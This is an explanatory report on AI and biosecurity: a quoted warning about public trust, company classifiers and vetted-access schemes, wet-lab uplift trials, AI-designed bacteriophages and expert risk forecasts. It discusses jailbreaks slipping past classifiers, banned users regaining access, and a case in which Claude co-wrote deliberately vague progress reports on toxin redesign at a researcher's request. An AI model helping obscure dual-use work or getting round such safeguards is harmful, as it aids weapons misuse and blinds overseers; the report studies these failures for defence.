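# The "one screw-up" warning: AI, biosecurity and public trust in science

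## What was said, by whom and in what setting

The "one screw-up" warning is an immunologist's remark that a single failure would destroy whatever trust the public still has in science. The Financial Times printed it in early September 2026, in a report on how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were trying to keep their artificial intelligence (AI) models from helping people create novel viruses or biological weapons. Biologists already use such models to search the literature, plan experiments and design molecules for new drugs, and the same abilities could help someone who wants to start an outbreak.

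### The remark and its path into print

The Financial Times report was online by 2 September. Its headline, reproduced in OODA Loop's trade-press brief *‘All it will take is one screw-up’*, began "All it will take is one screw-up". On 3 September, Semafor's short news summary *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (2026) ended with the same words and credited them to "an immunologist". The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) ran a longer version in its headline on 5 September, in which the speaker warned that with one screw-up "we will destroy any remaining trust" that people have in science. The immunologist's name remains unconfirmed.

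Semafor's summary puts the short quotation directly after a sentence on terrorist groups that already use AI, so it sounds like a warning about an attack. Public trust is at stake only in the longer wording. The two fragments probably belong to one sentence, but the Irish Times replaced some words with an ellipsis in its headline, and those words may have specified the kind of failure the speaker meant.

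### What "screw-up" and "we" could mean

As printed, the quotation could refer to at least three events: misuse of an AI model by an outsider, an accident in a legitimate laboratory, or the failure of a company's safeguard. Misuse would be a failure of biosecurity, which means measures against the deliberate misuse of biological agents, knowledge or materials, such as checks on who may order synthetic DNA. A laboratory accident would be a failure of biosafety, which means measures against accidental infection or release during legitimate work, such as sealed cabinets and protective clothing. A company safeguard that let a dangerous request through would also be a biosecurity failure, although the company's part would be an error rather than a crime.

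The newspaper context supports reading the remark as a warning about misuse. The Irish Times' summary line under the headline refers to executives and biosecurity experts who fear that future models could help users create novel viruses or bioweapons, and its photo caption notes the limits to what AI groups can do to prepare for "potential misuse". The wording of the remark fits this reading less well, because people do not usually call a terrorist attack a screw-up, and an immunologist who says "we" is unlikely to mean the attackers. The reading works only if the public would blame scientists for having produced the knowledge or the tools, which is plausible. The misuser could also be a scientist. About a week after the Financial Times report, Anthropic disclosed five cases of worrying research use of its Claude models, and the users were scientists, according to Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic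 report*.

The wording of the remark best fits a laboratory accident, though that reading fits the article least well. "Screw-up" is a natural word for a mistake in the lab, and "we" would mean researchers. On this reading, the remark also touches on a long dispute over gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties. Much of that work is uncontroversial, but the dispute concerns experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous. AI companies have had to take a position on such experiments. *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI's plan for using AI against biological threats, excludes help with "dangerous gain-of-function research", as a US executive order defines it, from the approved uses of the company's models.

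If the immunologist meant a failed safeguard, both "screw-up" and the subject of the article make sense, but "we" has to include both AI companies and scientists. Some scientists would object to being grouped with AI companies. For example, the virologist Angela Rasmussen stressed in *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn’t Throw Bioweapons* (2026) that virology is subject to institutional, local, federal and sometimes international rules, and she pointedly declined to speak for the practices of "other industries". It is unclear whether the public would draw the same distinction after a disaster.

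A real event may fit more than one of these categories. OpenAI's plan counts natural outbreaks, accidental releases and deliberate misuse as biological threats. Ashish Jha, who coordinated the White House response to COVID-19 in 2022 and 2023, said in Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026) that he worries less about a state deciding to use a biological weapon than about "an accidental release from a deliberate program". Such a release would be an accident in a laboratory that was never legitimate. Likewise, a single event could be both an attack carried out with an AI model's help and a failure of that model's safeguards.

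The distinction still matters for judging the warning because each reading calls for different evidence. Tests of how much AI models help novices are relevant mainly to misuse and safeguards, while records of laboratory accidents are relevant only to the careless technician. The readings also differ in who might be blamed. An accident would directly implicate scientists, whereas after an attack the public could blame the attacker, the AI company or the government rather than scientists.

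### The safeguards the companies had in place

According to OODA Loop's brief, the three companies were stepping up biological risk testing, access controls and other safeguards because they increasingly believed that new models may make biology the next field, after cybersecurity, that needs securing. The main obstacle is that biology is dual use, meaning that the same knowledge or tools can serve beneficial or harmful ends. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind reviews and investigates suspicious activity across the company's models, told the Financial Times that the information behind a bioweapon also goes into an antidote or a vaccine. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the examples of live vaccines, whose makers must grow the pathogen they want to prevent, and the blood-pressure drug captopril, which came out of research on toxic components of snake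 venom. A filter that blocked every dangerous-sounding topic would block a good deal of medicine, and a malicious user can disguise a harmful task as ordinary research.

Anthropic initially accepted that drawback. When it launched Fable 5, its most capable model open to the general public at the time, it blocked almost all biology queries because it had concluded that the model could give a malicious actor significant uplift, meaning capabilities that the actor could not find anywhere else. Uplift is how much better someone does at a task with an AI model than with other resources. Zhang, Knight and colleagues, in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, measure it against what people manage with the internet alone. By that measure, a model that repeats what any search engine would have found gives no uplift, however alarming its answers look.

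The blocking relies on classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for restricted biology. When a classifier flags something, the system passes the request to Opus 5, a model with weaker biological abilities. Anthropic trains the classifier on examples based on a written set of rules, and it can block harmless questions or miss dangerous ones. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are very probably harmless. In August 2026 it rewrote the rules in finer detail and retrained the classifier, and biology-related transfers to Opus 5 then fell by about 85% in its own testing. Everyday questions about symptoms or laboratory results now mostly go through, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5.

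A safeguard could fail because a classifier misses a dangerous request, or because someone uses a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests so that they slip past the classifier. Anthropic checked that the new version would still "generally" trigger on harmful and dual-use research content. That standard is sensible for most products, but it doesn't guarantee against the single failure the immunologist was talking about.

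Researchers who need the blocked abilities have to apply for them. By 3 September Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is open to everyone, while Mythos goes only to vetted users, including life scientists whom Anthropic enrols in partnership with the US government. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes the biological testing done before release: experts tried to get dangerous help from the model, automated tests were run, and a tabletop exercise paired PhD-level biologists with AI experts to see whether the model could match human specialists. Mythos 5.1 was more capable than its predecessor but did not reach the next risk tier in Anthropic's safety policy, so the company kept the existing safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that the company was still restricting the later Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations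 because of the model's abilities in cybersecurity and biology.

OpenAI also controls access by organisation. Its *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) presented a model for biological research that the company at first offered only to qualified business customers in the United States. Applicants must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have their own controls against misuse, and limit use to approved people in secure environments. On 11 September OpenAI opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide. Its June plan also calls for monitoring use and investigating abuse, and lets the company narrow or withdraw access later.

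In July, Google DeepMind's *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026) outlined a four-step process. Staff and outside specialists first work out how someone might misuse a model, then test the model against those threats, build in protections and monitor use. The company is also trying to adapt its watermarking technology to biology, so that firms that make DNA to order could recognise potentially risky sequences that came from an AI model.

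All of this comes from the companies' own descriptions. Vetting is attractive because it is often easier to judge an institution than a single ambiguous question. But once a scientist has legitimate access to a more permissive model, protection depends on that person's intentions and the laboratory's care, and there is then little difference between a company's failure and a scientist's.

### The comparison with cybersecurity

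Semafor's summary also cites an AI safety expert who warned of "a 'Mythos' moment for AI and Bio". This refers to Anthropic's Mythos model, which can find vulnerabilities in most software. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release and gave it only to selected organisations. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that there were about 200 of these by June, in industries including power, healthcare and communications. A Mythos moment in biology would presumably be a similar jump in ability, after which a company has to hold a model back while defenders prepare. To some extent this had already happened by September, when Anthropic was withholding its models' strongest biological abilities from the public.

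The analogy is weaker when it comes to measurement. Testers can give a model a simulated computer network and watch whether it breaks in. In biology the quick tests are written ones, and a good score does not establish that the model would help anyone at a laboratory bench. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) points out that the usual benchmarks assess factual knowledge and short tasks, and that researchers had hardly studied whether strong results translate into better human performance in physical laboratories. (LLM stands for large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots.)

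Finding out requires a wet-lab study, in which people do physical laboratory work rather than only answering questions or writing plans. In a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, researchers recruited employees who had never worked in a wet lab, gave some of them an AI reasoning model and others only the internet, and set them a sequence of standard procedures. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that a lack of skill often holds untrained people back more than a lack of knowledge, and that such studies are hard to do well and can take months to plan and run.

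The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, is funding a larger study with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on pandemic prevention. The Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes a design that again compares novices who have AI with novices who have only the internet. The study adds a formal ethics consent process for participants and a review of the results by an independent board of biosafety and national security experts before publication. These precautions are reasonable, but they take time, and companies release new models in the meantime. The study of "mid-2025" assistance appeared in February 2026. By the time such results are public, they usually describe a model that users have already replaced with a newer one.

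The problem also extends beyond chatbots to biological design tools, which are AI models that learn from biological data, such as protein or genome sequences, and propose new ones. At a meeting that the Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported on, several participants emphasised that language models can put knowledge and problem-solving within reach of more people, while others focused on design tools, which may extend what sophisticated actors can do. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that AI agents, which are general-purpose models with added planning, memory and the ability to operate other software, may, when combined with biological tools, create risks that neither presents to the same degree alone. Scientists have recently used AI to produce novel viruses, as Guerra (2026) notes in *Newly created viruses are a warning*.

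The most direct test of these tools would be to have one design a novel virus and then measure how virulent it was, but GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* says this would probably be too dangerous and too costly. It proposes that governments start with regular reviews of the published literature. Responsible testers will not fully demonstrate the ability that worries people most, so estimates of the danger have to rely on indirect evidence.

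### Two claims to test

The warning combines a claim about biology and technology with a claim about public opinion, and either could be true without the other.

The claim about biology and technology is that a serious failure is possible. Almost anything is possible in this area, so the claim is worth acting on only if at least one of three events could realistically happen: AI gives real help to someone with bad intentions, safeguards fail when they are needed, or a legitimate laboratory has an accident with consequences outside the lab.

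The immunologist claimed that one such failure would be enough to ruin public trust in "science", which is a broader target than scientists or research institutions. Trust in science is confidence in it as a way of finding things out. Trust in scientists is confidence in their competence and honesty, and trust in research institutions is confidence in the universities, agencies and companies that employ them. A person can think that experiments are the best route to the truth and still believe that a particular laboratory lied.

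A single failure can reach that target only if distrust spreads to people or fields that had no part in it. Researchers call this spillover, and scientific bodies often take it for granted. When the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2026) defended the former US government scientist Anthony Fauci in August, it argued that attacks on individual researchers undermine the entire scientific enterprise and erode public trust. That may be right, but it is an empirical claim, and the immunologist's warning depends on a strong version of it.

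The immunologist claimed more than spillover. "Any remaining trust" implies that much of it has already gone, which surveys can check. "One" means that a single failure is enough, and "destroy" means a collapse rather than a dip that passes in a year or two. The claim about trust is wrong if people blame only the laboratory or company responsible, or if their confidence drops and then recovers, even if the failure is as bad as the immunologist feared.

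## Laboratory tests and incident reports on AI and biological harm

Direct evidence on whether a serious failure is possible comes from controlled tests and company records. In the tests, researchers compare people who have AI with people who do not. This can separate the effect of AI from other influences, but responsible testers stop well short of making anything dangerous. AI companies also keep records of what their users do, and occasionally publish some of them. These records show real behaviour, but they have no comparison group and outsiders cannot check them.

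### The largest wet-lab trial

In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran what was then the largest public wet-lab trial of uplift. It recruited 153 participants, while earlier wet-lab studies, including the Los Alamos pilot, had ten at most. The Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio helped fund the trial, and its design matches the Forum's description of their joint study, so the two are almost certainly the same.

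*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a trial in which Active Site randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. None of the participants had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques, but half came from biological fields and 81% were undergraduates. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured what they could contribute without testing the companies' safeguards.

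Participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had safety training and a list of goals but no instructions for reaching them. The five tasks were measuring out small volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring genetic material. Together, these tasks represent the laboratory work of making a virus from scratch. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

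The main measure was whether participants completed the three central tasks (cells, DNA and virus). Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It therefore does not prove that AI gave novices no help.

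Some results suggested that AI helped participants make progress short of completion. In the cell task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant, at 79.7% against 62.5%, but that comparison leaves out those who gave up, and they may have differed between the groups. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

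After seeing the results, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The best reading is a modest benefit, and a very large average benefit from the AI models tested looks unlikely.

The immunologist's warning concerns a single failure, which needs only one capable person, so the average result doesn't quite address it. Nine of the 153 novices completed the central tasks, five of them without AI. This is less alarming than it sounds because Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and let people do the tasks separately. The researchers caution against concluding from the trial that a participant could set up a laboratory or complete a whole project, and against using their figures as a worst-case estimate.

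### Why good written answers did not carry over to the bench

AI helps novices a great deal with computer-based biology tasks. Zhang and colleagues gave novices eight sets of these tasks and found that those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had also been scored on four of the sets, and the novices with AI beat them on three. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 alone had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to an account of the trial by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Most of Active Site's participants failed even though they had access to o3.

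One explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical know-how people gain by doing and watching. Both of Active Site's groups named YouTube their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which makes sense if much of the difficulty was knowing what a technique looks like when done correctly.

The novices may also have used the models badly. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Similarly, in Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often scored higher than the people using them. Over the weeks of Active Site's trial, people with AI came to think less of its help, while people without it grew more convinced that it would have helped them.

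A third explanation is that the models were often wrong. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND reviewed the participants' conversations with the models. They found that the mid-2025 models frequently gave incorrect advice and that 2026 models are more accurate.

A better chatbot would change little if poor manual skill was the main obstacle, but if bad advice was a large part of it, the obstacle shrinks with each new model. The reanalysis supports the second explanation, but it measured the quality of advice. Only another trial could establish how many more people would succeed with better advice.

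Other SecureBio scientists doubt that inexperience offers much protection. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest kinds of misuse require only foundational laboratory skills, and that biosecurity professionals risk relying too heavily on novices' lack of them. Active Site's results partly support this view. The researchers had expected the cell task to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. However, far more people than expected failed at DNA assembly and virus production.

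### What is known about the models of late 2026

Participants in Active Site's trial used models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, with GPT-5 available only for the last two weeks, and several generations of models have been released since. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains that the company's tests clearly placed Opus 4 well below the level at which it could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. Anthropic considers the evidence for current models uncertain and no longer gives that assurance. The Opus 4 finding concerned sophisticated users rather than novices, so it does not explain the trial's weak result. But Anthropic's change of position is a good reason not to assume that the result holds for current models.

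Evidence about newer models is patchy, and most of it comes from tests done on computers. The AI company Reflection ran a trial in which novices wrote plans for a dangerous project, to test whether its new model Beam helped them more than Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Outside experts helped develop the scoring criteria. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the study as small and not statistically significant, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. The comparison was also narrower than Active Site's, because it measured how much Beam adds to what another AI model already offers. Two equally dangerous models would show no difference, which could look reassuring. Reflection has begun wet-lab trials for more capable models, but these are at an early stage.

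AI agents still lag in some abilities that matter in real research. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects up to a decision point and asked what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratory had actually decided. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely picked the right next one. However, a one-sentence hint was often enough to bring out the knowledge they needed, which suggests that a user who can supply the hint would get considerably more from the same model.

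*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity (2026)*, a review from September, raises the possibility that people with basic university training in biology gain more from AI than novices do, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Active Site found no sign that more experienced participants benefited more, but it could check this only on the cell task, and nearly everyone in the trial was a novice. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* calls for new study designs to measure how much AI helps experts, and for new randomised controlled trials (RCTs) about every six months. It also acknowledges that researchers do not yet know whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's effects outside the trial setting.

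Automation could also weaken the skill barrier. At Shanghai Jiao Tong University, scientists built a laboratory in which AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments and coordinate the equipment. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, points out that people still built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and dealt with some equipment failures, and that the demonstrations involved no living cells or animals. The work does not establish that a novice could do anything dangerous there, but it gives less reason to rely on novices' lack of hands-on skill as a lasting safeguard.

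The companies report their biological tests in system cards, the documents they publish with new models to describe abilities and risks. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 covers whether the model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support, invent new computational methods and carry out a simulated laboratory workflow on benign organisms (Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*). These tests measure what a strong scientific assistant can do, and none of them involves a person doing laboratory work. The formal biological risk ratings of the models that OpenAI and Anthropic released in November 2026 are unconfirmed. The latest confirmed rating is from September, when Mythos 5.1 had not reached Anthropic's next risk tier.

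### The AI-designed viruses

Uplift trials study people who follow advice from AI, while biological design tools raise the possibility that AI could propose an organism nobody has seen before. In August 2026, newspapers reported that scientists had used AI to create new viruses for the first time. Scientific American's *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?* notes that the team had already released the same study in September 2025 as a preprint, a paper posted before formal publication. The "new viruses" of 2026 and the "AI-designed bacteriophages" of 2025 are therefore the same piece of evidence.

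Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, used models trained on DNA to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. According to The New York Times (2026), the models generated about 700,000 candidates, the team selected and built 285 of them, and 16 of those (a little under 6%) produced working viruses.

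The 16 viruses infect a harmless laboratory bacterium and pose no threat to people. Some multiplied faster than the natural virus used as the starting point. *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* (King, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) also reports that a mixture of the new viruses quickly overcame bacteria that had become resistant to the natural one, while a comparable mixture of natural relatives could not. This is the study's most promising result for medicine, because doctors hope to use bacteriophages against infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

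The team kept viruses that infect humans, other animals, plants and fungi out of the models' training data, and its earlier tests had indicated that this stopped the models from designing such viruses. It chose a small, safe and very well-studied virus as its template, and it took precautions beyond the usual biosafety rules for such work. These precautions were sensible, and many were voluntary. In The New York Times, Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security praised the decision on training data and said that the researchers had no guidance from anyone on what they should do.

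Scientists disagreed about the danger partly because they disagreed about how much the AI had achieved. Oliver Crook, a protein chemist at Oxford, told The New York Times that the viruses were very similar to natural ones and relied on the same biology. A reviewer on PREreview, a site for public peer review, complained that the preprint lacked comparisons with simpler design methods, which made the AI's own contribution hard to judge. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, Simon Jackson of Waikato University said that half of the working viruses had acquired mutations, so natural evolution had apparently helped to improve the designs.

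Scientists also disagreed about how much protection the laboratory stage provides. Jordi García Ojalvo, a systems biologist in Barcelona, told the Science Media Centre that he saw less risk in AI design of biological material than in ordinary chatbots, because scientists must test each design individually and most designs fail. This argument is good for novices but weaker for a skilled and well-funded team, since the Stanford and Arc researchers got 16 successes from fewer than 300 attempts.

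The largest uncertainty is whether the method would work for viruses that infect people. Testbiotech's *AI-designed viruses created for the first time* warns that the method may be technically transferable. In Scientific American, Doni Bloomfield, who studies biosecurity law at Fordham University, urged great caution about extending the work to viruses that infect more complex life. Crook noted that only further experiments can show whether the success rate would hold for other groups of viruses. The main precaution is to leave dangerous viruses out of the training data, but Allison Berke of RAND pointed out that researchers do not know how far a model can extrapolate from general data to a virus that was left out.

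Novel sequences are also harder to check. Safety reviewers often judge a sequence by its resemblance to known ones, and *From prompts to genomes* explains that this evidence gets weaker as designs become less like natural sequences. Hanke asked, "What is the risk of what I've never seen before?" The bacteriophage study shows that AI can help experts produce working viruses with useful new properties, but it cannot answer Hanke's question or show whether anyone could do the same with a human pathogen.

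### Anthropic's five cases

Anthropic's September 2026 threat intelligence report is the best public source on whether anyone is trying to misuse AI, which tests and demonstrations cannot establish. It covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic wrote that, to its knowledge, no private company had previously published evidence of possible misuse of its platform for biological weapons development. The report describes five biological cases, and the table leaves out the organisms and substances involved.

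| Research | What raised concern | What Claude did |
|---|---|---|
| Gain-of-function work on a virus | Apparently civilian researchers planned to do the work at a military institute | Classifiers blocked the grant application, but Claude later gave editorial help with research documents |
| How an animal virus adapts to mammals | The work could produce a virus with greater pandemic potential | Anthropic's weakest models gave mostly clerical help with analysis and planning |
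| How a family of viruses escapes the immune system | The findings could help someone to weaken a virus or to strengthen one, and the user had covert access | Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application in about an hour |
| A library of venom molecules for new medicines | Some of the molecules could serve as painkillers and others could paralyse | Claude helped to build the library and a system for improving the molecules |
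| Redesign of toxins for a national research programme | The researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions vague in progress reports | Claude helped with the research and co-wrote the reports |

The users were working scientists, and Anthropic does not assert that any of them intended harm. The cases were difficult for the company because each project had a plausible benign purpose. Knowing which genes help a virus escape the immune system is as useful for making a weakened strain as for making a more dangerous one. Research on how an animal virus adapts to mammals can help health authorities recognise a natural threat early. The venom project's stated goal was new painkillers and antidepressants.

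Secrecy was an ambiguous warning sign. The users had evaded Anthropic's regional restrictions, and some had hidden what they were working on. A weapons scientist would have reason to do this, but so would an ordinary virologist who wanted a good AI model in a country where Anthropic does not sell one. Even an honest researcher may not know that a project is for weapons. Anthropic notes that the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

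*Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, in The New York Times, reported that Anthropic had no proof but erred on the side of caution because a missed case could be so severe. It banned the accounts, used what it had learned to improve its safeguards, and in the gain-of-function case informed government authorities and other AI companies. It withheld the names of the scientists and their institutions because publicity might endanger them. The newspaper described the cases as "potential plots", which goes further than the evidence. In the venom and toxin cases, for example, the stated reason for the bans was that the users had breached regional restrictions, a rule Anthropic could enforce without deciding whether the research was a weapons project.

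In the animal virus project, classifiers kept the researcher away from Anthropic's stronger models, and the company estimates that this limited the uplift. Bans were less effective, as the operator behind the access in the gain-of-function case was back within days. In the venom and toxin cases, the classifiers let most of the work through, as Anthropic had intended, because it built them mainly to stop novices from getting help with known weapons of catastrophic potential. Opus 5, which wrote the grant application, is the weaker model to which Fable 5 hands over flagged biology questions, so a weaker model can evidently still save a specialist a good deal of time.

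Anthropic concludes that classifiers alone cannot prevent harm while still allowing beneficial uses, and that companies should offer their models' strongest biological abilities only to vetted users. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic already runs such a programme, and only it can see the full conversations. Its estimates of how much Claude helped are also judgements, since nobody knows how the same scientists would have done without it.

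The five cases also do not indicate how common the problem is, because Anthropic picked them as notable examples. In a broader review of 30 days of activity that it associated with adversarial state institutions, the company found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic does not regard the cases as evidence of imminent biological threats from its models.

### The record of actual harm

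As of December 2026, there is no public record of a biological attack or outbreak that investigators have traced to help from AI. None of Anthropic's cases involved a release or an injury. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) lists the bacteriophage study in its incident monitor because of what might follow from it, but the entry, *AI Designs First Functioning Viruses Capable of Infecting Bacteria* (2025), records no direct harm to humans. In September 2026 Guerra was still urging governments to build defences before AI-enabled biological weapons became "demonstrably effective".

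This clean record deserves some weight. Models began to outscore virologists on written tests more than a year ago, and if those scores had translated easily into weapons, there might have been an attempt by now. But few people want to start an epidemic, so even if AI made them much more capable, the effect might not be visible for years. Investigators could also miss AI's role in an event, because a deliberate release can look like a natural outbreak and the evidence of AI help might exist only in private conversations.

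### How the evidence fits each kind of "screw-up"

If the immunologist meant misuse by an outsider, the evidence gives reason for concern but is weaker on whether AI would make that person capable of causing harm. AI greatly improves novices' written work, but in the best wet-lab trial, models that are now old gave participants at most a modest benefit. Nobody has published a comparable trial of the late-2026 models. A trained user is probably more worrying, because they can correct a model's mistakes and already have the practical skills that most of Active Site's participants lacked.

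A failed safeguard is the easiest of the three to document. Anthropic's report describes cases of people regaining access after a ban and of dual-use research that went ahead with a model's help. These were small failures with no known victims. A disaster would require a similar failure involving a user with harmful aims and the means to act on them, and there is no public evidence that this has happened.

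Very little research on AI covers accidents in legitimate laboratories. AI could increase the number of risky experiments by making them quicker to plan, and Anthropic noted that the work on the animal virus created an opportunity for a serious accident. But that danger comes from handling the virus, and such an accident can happen without AI. Still, if one of the five projects that alarmed Anthropic caused an outbreak, deliberately or not, the public could reasonably call it a failure of science, because the researchers had institutional backing.

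## What experts judge the risk to be, and where they disagree

Biological attacks are too rare to estimate their frequency by counting alone. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology put the total at fewer than a couple of dozen in all of history. Researchers therefore ask experts for probabilities. A good expert can consider things that no laboratory trial includes, such as how many people want to start an epidemic and how often the police would catch them. But experts can share a mistaken assumption, overrate a danger they have chosen to study, or have a product to sell. Their errors are hard to detect, because ten years without an epidemic would be unsurprising whether the true annual risk was 0.3% or 3%.

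### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments. The median expert gave a 0.3% chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. The median rose to 1.5% when the researchers asked the experts to assume that AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

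Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. The researchers found that OpenAI's o3 had already reached it by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers therefore implied a risk of 1.5% rather than 0.3%.

The experts also thought that safeguards would greatly reduce the risk. In a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to make a living virus, their median estimate of the risk was 1.25%, but it fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required DNA makers to screen customers and orders. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, adds that the first safeguard included keeping the most advanced models proprietary. That would be hard to achieve, since several companies publish models that anyone can download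 and modify.

A follow-up survey suggests that 1.5% was too high. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results of Active Site's wet-lab trial were known. By then o3's score was public and the event had been broadened to include outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, but the median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%. After participants were told that AI had given novices no clear advantage in the trial, 65 of them answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%.

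The two surveys used different panels, so they can be compared only loosely. Still, a high test score may have seemed more alarming as a hypothetical than after a model had achieved it with no visible consequences. The forecasters also treated laboratory skill as only one obstacle among several. If a repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, their median forecast would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%.

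The individual forecasts behind these medians vary widely. In the first round of the follow-up, the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Forecasts in an earlier tournament were similarly split by profession. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, the median biorisk expert put the chance of human extinction from an engineered pathogen at 1%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.01%.

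Another way to estimate the risk is to estimate each stage of an attack separately. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) does this for attacks by individuals and very small groups, leaving out states and accidents. Its model multiplies the number of people who could make a virus by the share who would try and the chance that an attack would grow into an epidemic. It gives an annual risk of 0.15%, rising to 1.0% if future AI could coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning. The 90% ranges overlap, at 0.02% to 1.4% and 0.15% to 13%. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave slightly lower medians of 0.1% and 0.6%.

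Righetti co-wrote the survey, and the Forecasting Research Institute helped to run the review, so the review is not independent confirmation of the survey. Righetti also recalls a less encouraging precedent, a 2005 survey for the US senator Richard Lugar in which experts put the likelihood of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%. The deadliest biological attack in modern US history is still the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people.

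### From one year to ten

Annual risks of this size sound negligible, but they accumulate. At 0.3% a year, the chance of getting through one year without such an epidemic is 99.7%. The chance of getting through ten is 0.997 multiplied by itself ten times over, or 0.997¹⁰, which is about 97.0%. That leaves a 3.0% chance of at least one epidemic in the decade. The same calculation for the other forecasts gives:

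| Forecast | Risk per year | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' baseline in 2025 | 0.3% | 3.0% |
| If AI matches a top team of virologists | 1.5% | 14.0% |
| If AI enables half of non-experts to make a virus, but safeguards are in place | 0.4% | 3.9% |
| Follow-up panel after the wet-lab trial | 0.2% | 2.0% |

The calculation assumes that the risk forecast for 2028 applies in every year and that the years are independent. The first assumption is doubtful. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) converted long-range forecasts into annual risks and found that experts and superforecasters both expected the annual risk of a genetically engineered pandemic to be higher between 2030 and 2050 than before 2030. If they are right, the ten-year figures are too low. The second assumption is a simplification, because whatever makes one year dangerous, such as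 a widely available tool, will probably still be there the next year.

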